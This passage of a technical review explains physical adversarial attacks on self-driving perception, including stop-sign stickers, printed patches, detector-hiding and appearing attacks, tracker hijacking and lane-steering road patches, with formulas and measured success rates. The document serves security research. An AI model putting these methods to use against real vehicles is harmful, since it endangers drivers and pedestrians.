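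The table gives the share of prints in which YOLO found a stop sign and, in brackets, that share relative to the unaltered prints.

| Print | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign | 57% (88%) | 29% (104%) |
| Iterative | 29% (45%) | 27% (96%) |
| L-BFGS | 34% (52%) | 33% (118%) |

At half a metre, the iterative attack removed more than half of the detections. At one and a half metres, it removed almost none.

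They also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a webcam on the windscreen, running YOLO on two frames a second. In one run, YOLO labelled an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest. Otherwise, the altered and unaltered prints gave similar results. Viewing angle also seemed to matter in the lab, where YOLO labelled an altered sign as a toilet from one angle at about 20 centimetres.

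The percentages make the A4 test look stronger than it is. At 1.5 metres, YOLO missed 72% of even the unaltered prints. The attack did weaken with distance, though. If it had remained as effective as at 0.5 metres, YOLO would have found about 13 of the 100 altered signs, but it found 27.

The majority vote is the weaker part of the argument because it assumes that attacks work less well at a distance, so that the car has already collected many correct readings by the time the perturbation starts to work. But Lu and colleagues also tried perturbations computed on a sign classifier, and one set worked better from farther away. These fast gradient sign patterns were coarser, and in a test on only 30 signs they cut YOLO's detection rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues took this to mean that each perturbation has some distance at which it works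 best. An attacker could then try to design one that works best at the distance where the car has to brake.

Most importantly, none of the attacks was built to work at more than one distance. Lu and colleagues recognised this and asked whether anyone could construct an example that works under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

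### Expectation over transformation

On 17 July 2017, OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* disputed "a claim from last week" about self-driving cars, evidently the one described above. It conceded that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile, since enlarging one altered picture of a cat by 0.2% restored the correct label. But it presented other images that fooled a classifier over a range of scales and angles.

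Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out the method, *expectation over transformation*. The attack looks for an image *x*′ that the network mislabels on average after a random transformation *t*, such as a rotation, a change of light or a new camera position:

maximise E[log *P*(*y*\* | *t*(*x*′)) − *λ* · *d*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*))], with *t* drawn at random from a distribution *T*

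*P* is the probability that the network gives to the wrong label *y*\*. The second term keeps the change small, and *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. *d* measures colour difference roughly as people perceive it, and it compares the two versions after the transformation because the object's appearance on camera is what matters.

The logarithm heavily penalises a pattern that works from only one viewpoint. Suppose that, across five views, pattern A gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 in one view and 0.01 in the other four. Its average log-probability is about −3.7. If pattern B gives the wrong label a probability of 0.6 in all five views, its average is about −0.5, so the search moves towards B.

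Nobody can compute the average over every possible view, so the attack estimates it from samples. For a solid object, *x* is the texture, the coloured surface that covers a 3D model, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a range for everything that may vary. For the printed objects, this included any rotation, a change in brightness by a factor of 0.5 to 2, errors in the printed colours and camera noise.
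2. Draw a batch of random combinations from these ranges. In their 3D simulations, Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40. They reused up to 80% of each batch in the next round, because calculating new poses is slow.
3. Render the object with its current texture under each combination.
4. Run the network on all the renderings, average the results, and compute the gradient with respect to the texture. This is easy for a fixed pose, because each pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant.
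5. Change the texture slightly in the direction of the gradient, bring any impossible colours back into range, and return to step 2.

The method treats printer errors as one more random transformation that the pattern must still work under, whereas the eyeglass attack avoids colours that print badly.

Inception v3 assigned the randomly chosen target label to an average of 96.4% of transformed views of 1,000 flat images. For 200 simulated 3D objects, the average was 83.4%, though some objects scored much lower. Athalye and colleagues then had a turtle and a baseball 3D-printed in colour and photographed each 100 times while walking around it and moving it up and down. The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photos, gave another wrong label in 16, and classified it correctly in 2. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59 photos, gave another wrong label in 31, and classified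 it correctly in 10. It classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

The turtle is much stronger evidence against the objection about angle than against the one about distance. The simulated camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2, while the two distances in the A4 test differed by a factor of three. A wider range is possible in principle, but Athalye and colleagues found that more variation generally requires a larger perturbation. They also attacked a classifier they had full access to, and did not test a detector.

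Eykholt and colleagues answered the same objection with their stop-sign stickers, which they computed from many photographs of real signs. Lu's group doubted for a little longer that physical attacks could fool detectors, and in October 2017 it published *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. By December, it had reported physical objects of its own that fooled detectors, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*.

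### Patches that anyone can see

The turtle still had to look like a turtle to people. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues did not try to hide the change. They used an *adversarial patch*, a visible printed pattern, confined to one area, that changes what a model reports. They argued that many systems run without a person checking each input, and that someone who does notice a strange sticker may take it for art.

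They used a version of expectation over transformation:

maximise E[log *P*(*y*\* | *A*(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*))], over random images *x*, locations *l* and transformations *t*

*A* pastes the patch *p* into the picture *x* at location *l*, after rotating or resizing it by *t*. The patch isn't penalized for being visible. The average also runs over different pictures, so the patch has to work against any background. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know the scene in advance, and can share the patch online for others to print.

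Brown and colleagues trained one patch on five ImageNet classifiers together. One of these, VGG16, labelled a photo of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the printed patch next to the banana, VGG16 labelled the photo "toaster" with 99% confidence. They think the attack works because the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. A photo may show several things but has only one correct label, so classifiers learn to pick out the most prominent item.

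Patches trained on four of the classifiers also worked on the fifth when inserted digitally, and did far better than a picture of a real toaster. On a phone app from another developer, the printed patch had some effect only if it filled a large part of the picture. Brown and colleagues suggest this may be because they hadn't optimised its colours for printing.

Brown and colleagues expected a detector to report both the banana and a toaster, so hiding an object from a detector requires a different objective. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) designed a patch about 40 centimetres square that a person holds in front of their body to avoid detection by YOLOv2. People are harder to hide than stop signs because their shape, clothing and pose vary.

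They ran the detector on pedestrian photos and pasted the patch onto the middle of each person it found, with random changes in size, brightness, contrast and noise and random rotations of up to 20 degrees. Then they adjusted the patch to lower a version of the non-printability score, the total variation, and the detector's highest *objectness* score, its estimate of how likely a box is to contain an object of any kind.

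On test photos with a patch designed to lower the objectness score added digitally, YOLOv2 detected 26.46% of the people it had detected without the patch. With a patch of random noise, it detected 87.14%, so covering part of the body explains little of the effect. A patch designed to lower the "person" score instead left 77.58% detected and tended to make YOLOv2 label the person as another object. One patch designed to lower the product of the two scores looked like a teddy bear.

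The evidence for the printed patch is weaker. Thys and colleagues filmed people holding it and reported that it seemed to work quite well if held in the right position, but they didn't count how often it worked. It also transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design. Thys and colleagues hoped to put the pattern on a T-shirt, and *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes later patches that people wore on their clothes.

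## Stickers and posters on road signs

An attacker who targets a stop sign has to work with the existing sign, and the altered sign has to fool the car both from a distance and close up. In 2017 Eykholt and colleagues published a method for this called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It takes two ideas from earlier physical attacks, averaging over many views and penalising colours that a printer can't reproduce, and adds a way to confine the change to a few stickers.

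### The formula behind the stickers

RP2 looks for the perturbation *δ* that solves:

minimise *λ* · ‖*M* · *δ*‖ₚ + NPS(*M* · *δ*) + E[*L*(*x*ᵢ + *T*ᵢ(*M* · *δ*), *y*\*)]

The last term pushes the classifier toward the wrong label. *L* is the loss for that label *y*\*, say Speed Limit 45, and E averages it over many pictures *x*ᵢ of the sign. Some are photographs taken from various distances and angles and in different light. Software makes further versions by cropping at random, changing the brightness and distorting the geometry. Athalye's group used only computed variations for expectation over transformation, and Eykholt and colleagues believed these could miss physical effects that nobody had thought to simulate. The drawback of using photographs is that the attacker has to take them.

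The search computes one set of stickers for a sign seen face-on, and the alignment function *T*ᵢ moves, turns and shrinks them to fit the sign in each picture. If the sign in one photo is tilted by ten degrees, the stickers are tilted by ten degrees too.

*M* is the mask, a grid the size of the image with a 1 wherever a sticker may go and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the changes by *M* removes any that fall outside the allowed area. Earlier digital attacks also altered the background, but an attacker can't alter the sky behind a real stop sign. The mask also gives the stickers their graffiti-like shape.

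NPS is the non-printability score from the eyeglass attack. The first term penalises the size of the change, and *λ* sets the weight of that penalty, so a large *λ* makes the change faint. The attack on a Right Turn sign used a large *λ* and a mask that covered only the arrow, which made the arrow look faded.

The position of the stickers affected the results, so the researchers chose it in two passes:

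1. Let the mask cover the whole sign, and measure the size of the change with the *L*₁ norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. Look at where the change ends up.
2. Draw a new mask over those areas, and compute the stickers again with the *L*₂ norm.

Changing each of 100 pixel values by 0.01 and changing a single value by 1 both give an *L*₁ norm of 1, so the search can concentrate the change in the few places where it does the most damage. The *L*₂ norm is 0.1 for the spread-out change and 1 for the concentrated one, so the second pass favors spreading the change across the sticker.

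The attacker then prints the result, cuts out the stickers and puts them on the sign.

### Results in the lab and from a moving car

Eykholt and colleagues tested RP2 on LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, two sign classifiers they had trained themselves. In the lab, they photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away (about 1.5 to 12 metres). They used the widest angles, 45 and 60 degrees, only at 5 feet, and photographed signs head-on from 25 feet or more. This roughly matches a car's approach, since a sign moves off to the side as the car reaches it. A photo counted as a success only if the classifier gave the target label and had correctly classified an unaltered sign from the same position.

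For the drive-by test, the researchers fixed a smartphone in a car, started filming about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign and drove straight towards it at up to 20 miles per hour. They classified every tenth frame. Using every fifteenth frame made no significant difference.

| Attack | Classifier | Target label | Lab | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign poster with subtle changes | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
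| Stop sign with graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 66.67% | – |
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
| Right Turn poster with faded arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.33% | – |

The poster was a full-size print of the sign and covered the sign's whole face. The graffiti stickers spelled LOVE and HATE, and the abstract ones were plain black and white blocks.

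The graffiti attack's 66.67% success rate understates its usefulness to an attacker, because four of the five failures were at five feet, where a car has already stopped or run the sign. At ten feet and beyond, the stickers worked in nine of the ten positions. LISA-CNN rarely had high confidence in its wrong answers, however. With the abstract stickers, its confidence in Speed Limit 45 ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, and at five feet and 45 degrees "stop" was a close second at 0.31. A system that ignores low-confidence readings would have rejected some of these misclassifications. GTSRB-CNN's confidence was much higher, at 0.95 or above in most positions where the attack worked.

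In four positions, the faded arrow failed to produce the target label, but LISA-CNN still misclassified the right-turn sign, three times as Added Lane and once as Yield. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that warning signs look so alike that a small change is enough to confuse the classifier.

To test whether the method worked on objects other than signs, the researchers also put stickers on household objects and photographed them for Inception v3, a general photo classifier. It labelled a microwave as a phone in nine of ten positions. It misclassified a coffee mug in all 14 positions, labelling it as a cash machine in ten.

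In the drive-by test with abstract stickers, the classifier read the sign as Speed Limit 45 in roughly six of every seven frames, so a majority vote over the whole approach would still have produced that wrong reading. At least for a classifier whose weights the attacker has, this rebuts the claim Lu's group made earlier in 2017 that voting over frames would correct a physical attack.

### Hand-cropped signs

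Cropping the signs by hand also helped the attack, because the researchers had computed the stickers using similarly neat crops. A car's software would crop less neatly.

When Eykholt and colleagues repeated the abstract sticker test with random crops that kept most of the sign in view, targeted success fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still gave a wrong label 90% and 100% of the time, respectively, so the cropping mostly reduced the attacker's control over which wrong label they gave. The overall error rates matter more for road safety, because a car misses the stop sign whether it reads "yield" or "keep right".

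Lu's group made a more serious objection in October 2017. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, they showed that the stickered signs fooled neither of two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. They argued that cropping and resizing a sign poorly imitates what a detector does. A detector has to find the sign itself and can't place a box around it very precisely, so a pattern has to work wherever the box falls, at every scale and angle, and in any light.

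The detectors still recognized the stop sign with the stickers on it, and a detector is the kind of network that would look for the sign first. The stickers had not been designed to fool detectors, though, so the test showed only that an attack on a classifier does not automatically work on a detector.

### Hiding a sign from a detector

Two months later, the same sceptics built their own attack in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They filmed approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each of 12 videos. In every frame they marked the sign's eight corners by hand, so that software could paste a pattern onto it at the right size and angle. They then changed the pattern in steps of one unit out of 255 per pixel value to lower Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score across the frames. The search took hundreds or thousands of steps, because larger steps stalled it.

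An almost invisible change was enough to fool the detector on a single image, but a pattern that worked across views had to alter the sign heavily. The researchers printed three such patterns at full size, stuck them on a real stop sign and drove past. The two milder patterns had little effect. Faster R-CNN detected the altered signs in just over half of the frames, about as often as it detected an ordinary sign nearby.

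The third pattern was extreme. When the signs stood against trees, Faster R-CNN found the altered sign in only 13 of 77 frames and the ordinary one in 71 of 77. The gap was smaller against sky, where it found the altered sign in 65 of 132 frames and the ordinary one in 80 of 128, and close up it found the altered sign in 48 of 51 frames. These comparisons are rough because the ordinary sign was smaller, 20 inches across rather than 30. When the researchers confined the change to a small area, as a sticker would, the attack worked only occasionally, even on image files. They concluded that the step in which a detector predicts its bounding boxes acts as a natural defence.

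Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) had more success with stickers in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. They adapted RP2 to YOLO v2, which divides the image into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, 1,805 in all. YOLO v2 detects a stop sign if the stop-sign probability for any box is high enough. The new loss is therefore the highest stop-sign probability in any box, and the attack lowers it until it falls below the detection threshold.

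They also placed and rotated the sign at random in each round of the search. The first versions had failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the picture, probably because a detector also uses the surroundings. Finally, they replaced the size penalty, which gave blocky patterns that stopped working at a distance, with total variation, the smoothness penalty from the eyeglass attack.

They filmed from 30 feet (9 metres) until the sign left the picture. They also ran the videos through Faster R-CNN, whose internals they had not used. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector found no stop sign.

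| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The attack on YOLO v2 weakened outdoors but still hid the sign in most frames. It mostly failed to transfer to Faster R-CNN outdoors, and the stickers' 18.9% success rate is consistent with the trouble Lu's group had fooling that detector with a small pattern. The figures may slightly overstate the attack's success because they count every frame without a detection, including any in which the detector would have missed a clean sign, and this version of Faster R-CNN reported only objects it detected with at least 80% confidence.

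Eykholt and colleagues noticed that the stickers worked especially poorly when part of the sign was outside the picture, since one of the two stickers might then be missing. Poor light, long distances and sharp angles also blurred the details of the pattern but left the sign's shape, colour and lettering recognisable. The researchers suggested that an attack for those conditions would have to change the sign's outline, for example with attachments around its edge. They acknowledged that they had not yet tested the stickers from a moving vehicle.

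In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) filmed their altered stop signs from a moving car. They attacked Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then labels each one. Several overlapping regions can cover the same stop sign, so the attack has to change the label in all of them at once. It averages the loss over every proposed region, and then over random backgrounds, sizes and angles.

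Faster R-CNN discards overlapping regions between its two stages, and this all-or-nothing pruning has no useful gradient. In each round, Chen and colleagues therefore ran the first stage normally, treated the surviving regions as fixed, and computed the gradient through the second stage only.

The researchers changed only the red part of the sign and kept the white letters, because they had found that people notice colour changes more on light surfaces. In 15 indoor photos of a sign designed to be detected as a person, the detector labelled it a person in 87% and did not label it a stop sign in 93%. With a fainter version of the same pattern, both rates were 13%.

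For the drive-by tests, the researchers put the altered sign next to a real one in a parking lot and drove towards both from about 200 feet (60 metres) away at 5 to 15 miles per hour.

| Pattern | Frames | Read as stop sign | Read as something else | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target "person" | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Target "sports ball" | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Any wrong label | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

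Faster R-CNN found the real sign in every frame but read the altered signs as a stop sign in only one of 1,217 frames. This is far more convincing than the earlier results because the control rules out distance, weather and a weak detector as explanations. The vandalism was much heavier than a few stickers, though. Chen and colleagues expected that a person would probably notice the change but still recognise the sign. They also pointed out that ordinary wear doesn't have this effect, since real stop signs with graffiti, stickers or weather damage in the COCO photo collection were still detected with confidence.

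The patterns worked poorly against detectors they weren't designed to fool. Chen and colleagues showed their indoor photos to other detectors trained on the same data, and counted the attack as a failure whenever a detector found a stop sign. Six of the seven other detectors found it in all 15 photos of the "any wrong label" pattern, which had hidden the sign most completely on the road. The "person" pattern did better against a few detectors, but several still found the sign in 13 or more photos.

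Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Seeing isn't Believing* that detection depends partly on whether an object is in a plausible place. A detector may still find a weakly altered stop sign if it stands on a pole by a road, so an attack developed only on arbitrary backgrounds can look stronger than it is. Their software therefore searched the web for photos of stop signs and roads. If a photo contained a stop sign, the software replaced it with the altered one at the same size and angle. Otherwise, it added the altered sign beside the road.

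They also attacked the detector's intermediate layers. If *C* is the detector's confidence that a box holds an object, *p* the probability of "stop sign", and *d* the difference between the features that the network computes from the altered sign and from a clean one, the attack solves:

minimise *C* + *p* + 0.1/*d*

The last term shrinks as *d* grows, so the search favors changes that disturb the sign's features before they reach the output. Zhao and colleagues credit this term with about a 7% gain in distance and angle.

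The researchers bought a real stop sign, covered 20% to 25% of it with stickers made on a desktop printer, and filmed it from 5 to 25 metres away. The stickers hid the sign from the YOLO v3 object detector in an average of 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres. They worked in 83% of frames filmed from 60 degrees to the side and 60% of frames filmed from straight ahead.

The weaker results are the relevant ones for a car, because a driver who keeps to the lane sees the sign from nearly straight ahead and, at 30 miles per hour, has to start braking at around 15 metres. If the detector still finds the sign in three or four frames out of ten at that point, a tracker may be able to keep track of it. Zhao and colleagues report better transfer than *ShapeShifter*, with success of up to 90% indoors and 72% outdoors on three detectors they had not attacked directly. Success rates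 were much lower when other researchers later tried physical attacks on production cars.

### Posters and logos that pass for signs

An attacker doesn't need access to a road sign for an appearing attack, which makes a detector report an object that isn't there. Eykholt and colleagues tried one against YOLO v2 with a sticker designed to go on any flat surface. The search for the sticker's pattern first raises the detector's confidence that some box contains an object until it passes 0.2, then raises the probability that the object is a stop sign. Their version of YOLO v2 kept any box for which the product of these two numbers exceeded 0.1, so once the confidence passed 0.2, a probability above 50% was enough.

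The researchers stuck several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within ten feet. YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The researchers called these results preliminary. They had spent much less time on this attack, and it was sensitive to the sticker's size, its surroundings and camera movement.

Distance is the main difficulty, because a poster that fills much of the picture from three metres takes up very little of it from 25. Zhao and colleagues addressed this by nesting one pattern inside another. YOLO v3 detects objects at three scales and outputs detections from all of them. The researchers judged the part that handles small objects easiest to fool, since it has the fewest pixels to work with. The whole poster looks small from far away, but only its centre does from close up, so the search adjusted the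 whole pattern when the simulated poster took up little of the picture and only the middle when it took up much of it.

On a cloudy day, a 60-centimetre poster made YOLO v3 report a stop sign in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, from every angle tested. From straight ahead, the rate stayed above 80% out to 25 metres. In sunshine it dropped rapidly beyond 15 metres, which Zhao and colleagues attributed to reflections. This attack works best up close and head-on, which makes sense because the camera has to capture the poster's pattern clearly. Their hiding attack works best from far away and from the side, since anything that makes a sign harder to see also helps to hide it.

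In *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) disguised false traffic signs as company logos or as round signs with arbitrary text, such as "Hello, World". They altered each logo or blank sign until a classifier read it as a traffic sign. The full version of their paper is called *DARTS*.

They tested a two-part recognition system. The Hough transform, a standard geometric method, looked for circles in each frame, and a neural network trained on the German signs then labelled each circle. Plenty of round things that aren't traffic signs pass the first step. The system can normally discard them because the network gives them low confidence scores and its labels change from frame to frame. In one example, the network labelled an ordinary logo "bicycles crossing" with a confidence of 0.59, and the system rejected it. The network labelled the altered logo "stop" with a confidence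 of 1.0.

The attack combines Carlini and Wagner's loss on raw scores with an average over random changes in perspective, brightness and resolution. It also contains an unusual size penalty:

max(‖*δ*‖ₚ, *L*)

Here *L* is a fixed number instead of a loss. Making the change smaller than *L* brings no further benefit, so the search isn't pushed toward patterns so small that printing and filming would destroy them. The attacker needs only one picture of the starting image, whereas RP2 needs a set of photographs.

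Random transformations undid 89.75% of ordinary Carlini and Wagner attacks on images of German road signs, but only 3.6% of attacks made with Sitawarin and colleagues' method. The researchers then printed posters 30 inches across and drove towards them from about 80 feet (24 metres) away at around 10 miles per hour. In frames where the sign was detected, the network gave the attacker's chosen label 95.74% of the time for an altered traffic sign, 95.24% for a custom sign and 56.60% for a logo.

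In their summary, the researchers claim success "in excess of 95%" in the physical world, but the logos, the most original part of the attack, fell short of that. Logos are also the hardest case, because a familiar image has to stay recognisable, whereas a custom sign can have any colours inside its letters. All three figures exclude frames in which the circle finder missed the poster. The researchers tried only two posters of each kind, again on a network they had trained and could inspect.

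### Light, shadow and the edge of the sign

Stickers and posters stay where the attacker put them, so anyone passing may notice and remove them. Some researchers have therefore attacked signs with light. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks that use projectors, laser beams, neon light, reflected light and shadows. These can work from a distance and leave no trace when the attacker switches off the light or walks away. But projectors and special lamps are expensive, and the attacks depend on the lighting around the sign.

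Ji and colleagues wanted a printed attack that people would overlook. Drivers look at the number or arrow in the middle of a sign, so the researchers put the perturbation in a thin ring around the edge. A segmentation tool traces the sign's outline in each picture. The ring is about 4% as wide as the picture's shorter side and covers less than a tenth of the pixels on average. A second neural network fills in the ring, and is trained to fool the sign classifier while keeping the ring's colours and textures close to those of the surrounding area. Signs follow national standards for shape and size, so a ring would be easy to position.

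On image files of Chinese road signs, the best success rates against four classifiers ranged from 80.08% to 91.95%. A shadow attack succeeded about as often against the one classifier used to compare methods, but it changed pixel values three times as much on average. The paper's evidence that people would overlook the ring consists of software-calculated similarity scores of this kind.

For the physical test, Ji and colleagues printed altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, at up to 15 degrees to the side, and cropped the photos before classifying them. The attack succeeded on 78.3% of photos with GTSRB-CNN, the model they had used to compute the patterns, and its success rate on that model fell as the camera moved back. With the other three classifiers, it succeeded on 43.3% to 51.7% of photos.

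These are decent results for such a thin ring, but the test is easier than the ones from 2018. It involves no detector and no moving camera, and GTSRB-CNN shares its name and lineage with the classifier that Eykholt's group attacked in 2017. The A4 sheets and the distances also resemble those in the test that Lu's group used to argue that there was no need to worry. An A4 print is at most 21 centimetres wide and an American stop sign is about 76, so a photo of the print from 1.5 metres shows the sign about as large as a real one would look from five and a half metres. At 30 miles per hour, a car has to start braking almost three times as far away to stop at the sign.

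## Simulated driving and the effect of a misread sign

The tests of stickers and posters counted frames individually. A car's tracker fills short gaps, so an attack's effect on the whole car depends on which frames it spoils before the braking point and how many in a row.

### How many frames an attack has to spoil

A typical tracker has two thresholds. It starts to follow an object once the detector has found it in *H* frames in a row, which filters out false alarms. It drops the object after *R* frames in a row without a detection. Until then, it predicts the object's position from its past movement.

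A car travelling at 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 metres per second, with a camera that records 20 frames per second, moves 0.67 metres between frames. At a constant deceleration *a*, a car at speed *v* needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop, so this car needs 15 metres if it brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared. If the detector can first find the sign at 35 metres and the car brakes as late as possible, the system has 20 metres, or 30 frames, in which to detect the sign.

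Wang and colleagues list *H* = 4 and *R* = 6 as the settings of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. If the tracker is already following the sign, the attacker must hide it in six consecutive frames just before the braking point, between about 19 and 15 metres. A single detection in those frames restarts the count. With *R* = 40, the tracker would keep the sign for two seconds, during which the car would travel 27 metres. The car would reach the braking point before the tracker dropped the sign, so the attacker would have to prevent the tracker from picking it up at all.

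That is easier than it sounds, because the attacker only has to prevent a run of four consecutive detections. If an attack had an independent 70% chance of hiding the sign in each frame, it would keep the sign off the tracker's list in about 85% of approaches. Some attacks from 2018 had average success rates of about 70%, so by this estimate they should often have worked on a whole car.

### Stop signs in a simulated car

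In a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues tested this in a *closed loop*, where the car's response to one frame affects what it sees in the next. They printed full-size stop signs with three published hiding attacks: the stickers that Eykholt's group designed for YOLO v2, the attack by Zhao's group, and a newer one from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). They rebuilt two of the attacks because they couldn't obtain the original code.

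The researchers filmed each sign from the driving lane, from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often the detectors found it in each of nine distance ranges. They then tested the effect on driving in SVL, a simulator, without drawing the altered signs there. The simulator supplied correct detections of a stop sign, and software randomly deleted some of them to match the detection rate measured at each distance. The rest of the simulated car consisted of a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and the speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The car made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

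None of the attacks made the car run a stop sign in any setting where it reliably stopped for an unaltered one. Their average success rates at the model level ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%.

The 71.2% figure is for the stickers against YOLO v2, and it is misleading because it averages all nine distance ranges, including those beyond 20 metres, where YOLO v2 missed even the unaltered sign. At 10 to 15 metres, where a car travelling at 25 miles per hour has to decide whether to brake, YOLO v2 found the stickered sign in 76.2% of frames. That was slightly more often than it found the unaltered one, so the stickers did not reduce detection at that distance. The attack by Zhao's group had a similar problem. YOLO v3 still found that sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, and the tracker had picked it up before the car needed to brake.

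Wang and colleagues traced the failures to two choices in how earlier researchers computed their patterns. The first was to sample all sizes of the sign in the picture equally often, which gave too much weight to large, close signs. A sign of width *L* at distance *D* appears *s* = *fL*/*D* pixels wide, where *f* is the camera's focal length. At a steady speed, the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/*s*². As the sign grows from 40 to 41 pixels, the camera records about four times as many frames as when it grows from 80 to 81.

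They had also chosen the range of sizes without considering the car. An attack can affect whether the car stops only between the point where the detector can first find the sign and the point where the car must brake. Wang and colleagues restricted the search to that stretch and sampled sizes in the right proportions. Against YOLO v5, the 2022 attack's success rate at 20 to 25 metres rose from 11.8% to 93.4%.

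The table gives the share of runs in which the car ran the sign after this redesign. The share was 0% for the original versions in every case shown. Dashes mark speeds at which the car didn't reliably stop even for an unaltered sign.

| Attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers, YOLO v2 | 100% | – | – |
| 2022 attack, YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| 2022 attack, YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

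Speed helps the attacker because a faster car has to start braking farther from the sign, where the sign looks small and is easy to hide. The 10% result also needed an extra smoothness penalty, and the attack never worked at that speed without it. Each change alone raised the violation rate by 20 to 28 percentage points on average, and the two together raised it by around 70.

The original attacks' zero violation rates depend partly on how hard the car brakes. At 35 miles per hour, the original attack on YOLO v5 caused no violations at a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. At a gentler 3.4, which requires the car to detect the sign much earlier, it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source system. For pedestrians, Wang and colleagues tested a pattern from *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020) that hides the person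 wearing it from detection. The original pattern led to collisions in 47% of runs on average, and their redesign raised this to 82%.

### Turning the tracker against the car

An attack needs many frames to hide an object from a tracker, but only a few to make the tracker mispredict where the object is going. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) calls the latter *tracker hijacking*. A patch on the back of a car makes the detector replace the real box around the car with one slightly to the side. The attack shifts the false box as far as it can while keeping it close enough for the tracker to match it to the same car. The tracker then estimates that the car is moving sideways and keeps predicting that movement after the attack stops.

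When the detector finds the real car again, the car may be too far from its predicted position for the tracker to match the two. The tracker then treats the car as a new object and leaves it out for *H* frames, while the false track lasts for up to *R* frames. Jia and colleagues used *H* = 6 and *R* = 60 at 30 frames a second, so the real car is missing for 0.2 seconds and the false track can last for two seconds.

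Jia and colleagues tested this attack on 20 recorded clips of street driving, with YOLO v3 as the detector. Attacking three consecutive frames hijacked the tracker nearly every time, while only hiding the car for three frames disrupted tracking at most 25% of the time. They calculated that hiding alone would need a success rate above 98%, since hiding the car in 59 of 60 frames is not enough. If the frames were independent, even that rate would hide the car for 60 frames in a row only about a third of the time.

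The test used recorded clips, which don't respond to the tracker's mistakes, so it was not closed-loop. The software also computed a new pattern for each frame, and a printed patch can't change that way. Of the two dangers the paper describes, the more plausible is an emergency stop triggered by a parked car that seems to pull out for two seconds. Losing sight of the car in front for 0.2 seconds would matter only when there was very little margin for error.

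### Steering a car out of its lane

A single error also has little effect on lane centering, a driver-assistance function that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. OpenPilot limits changes in the steering angle to 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) calculated that even if one bad frame triggers a command for a sharp turn, a car travelling at 45 miles per hour moves at most 0.3 millimetres sideways before the next frame arrives.

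An attack therefore has to work on many frames in a row, and each success changes the frames that follow, because the camera on a car that has drifted left records a different strip of road. Sato and colleagues predicted those later frames with a model of the car's motion while computing a pattern for a road patch that resembles a dirty repair. The pattern uses only shades of grey darker than the lane markings and leaves the markings in place, but it makes the network detect a lane that bends to one side.

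An attack counted as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, which the researchers took as a driver's average reaction time. In 80 scenarios built from real driving recordings, with the patch inserted digitally, at least 97.5% of attacks succeeded, taking 0.9 seconds or less on average. Much of this success came from the motion model. Compared with ordinary expectation over transformation, it raised the success rate from 50% to 100% with a 36-metre patch and from zero to 66.25% with a 12-metre patch.

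In the SVL simulator, OpenPilot drove over the patch from 18 starting positions, ten times each, on a motorway and on a local road. It hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time. The patch was 70 metres long, so laying it would take much more work than putting stickers on a sign. The researchers had OpenPilot's full source code and couldn't test closed systems such as Tesla's.

### Fooling the camera and the lidar together

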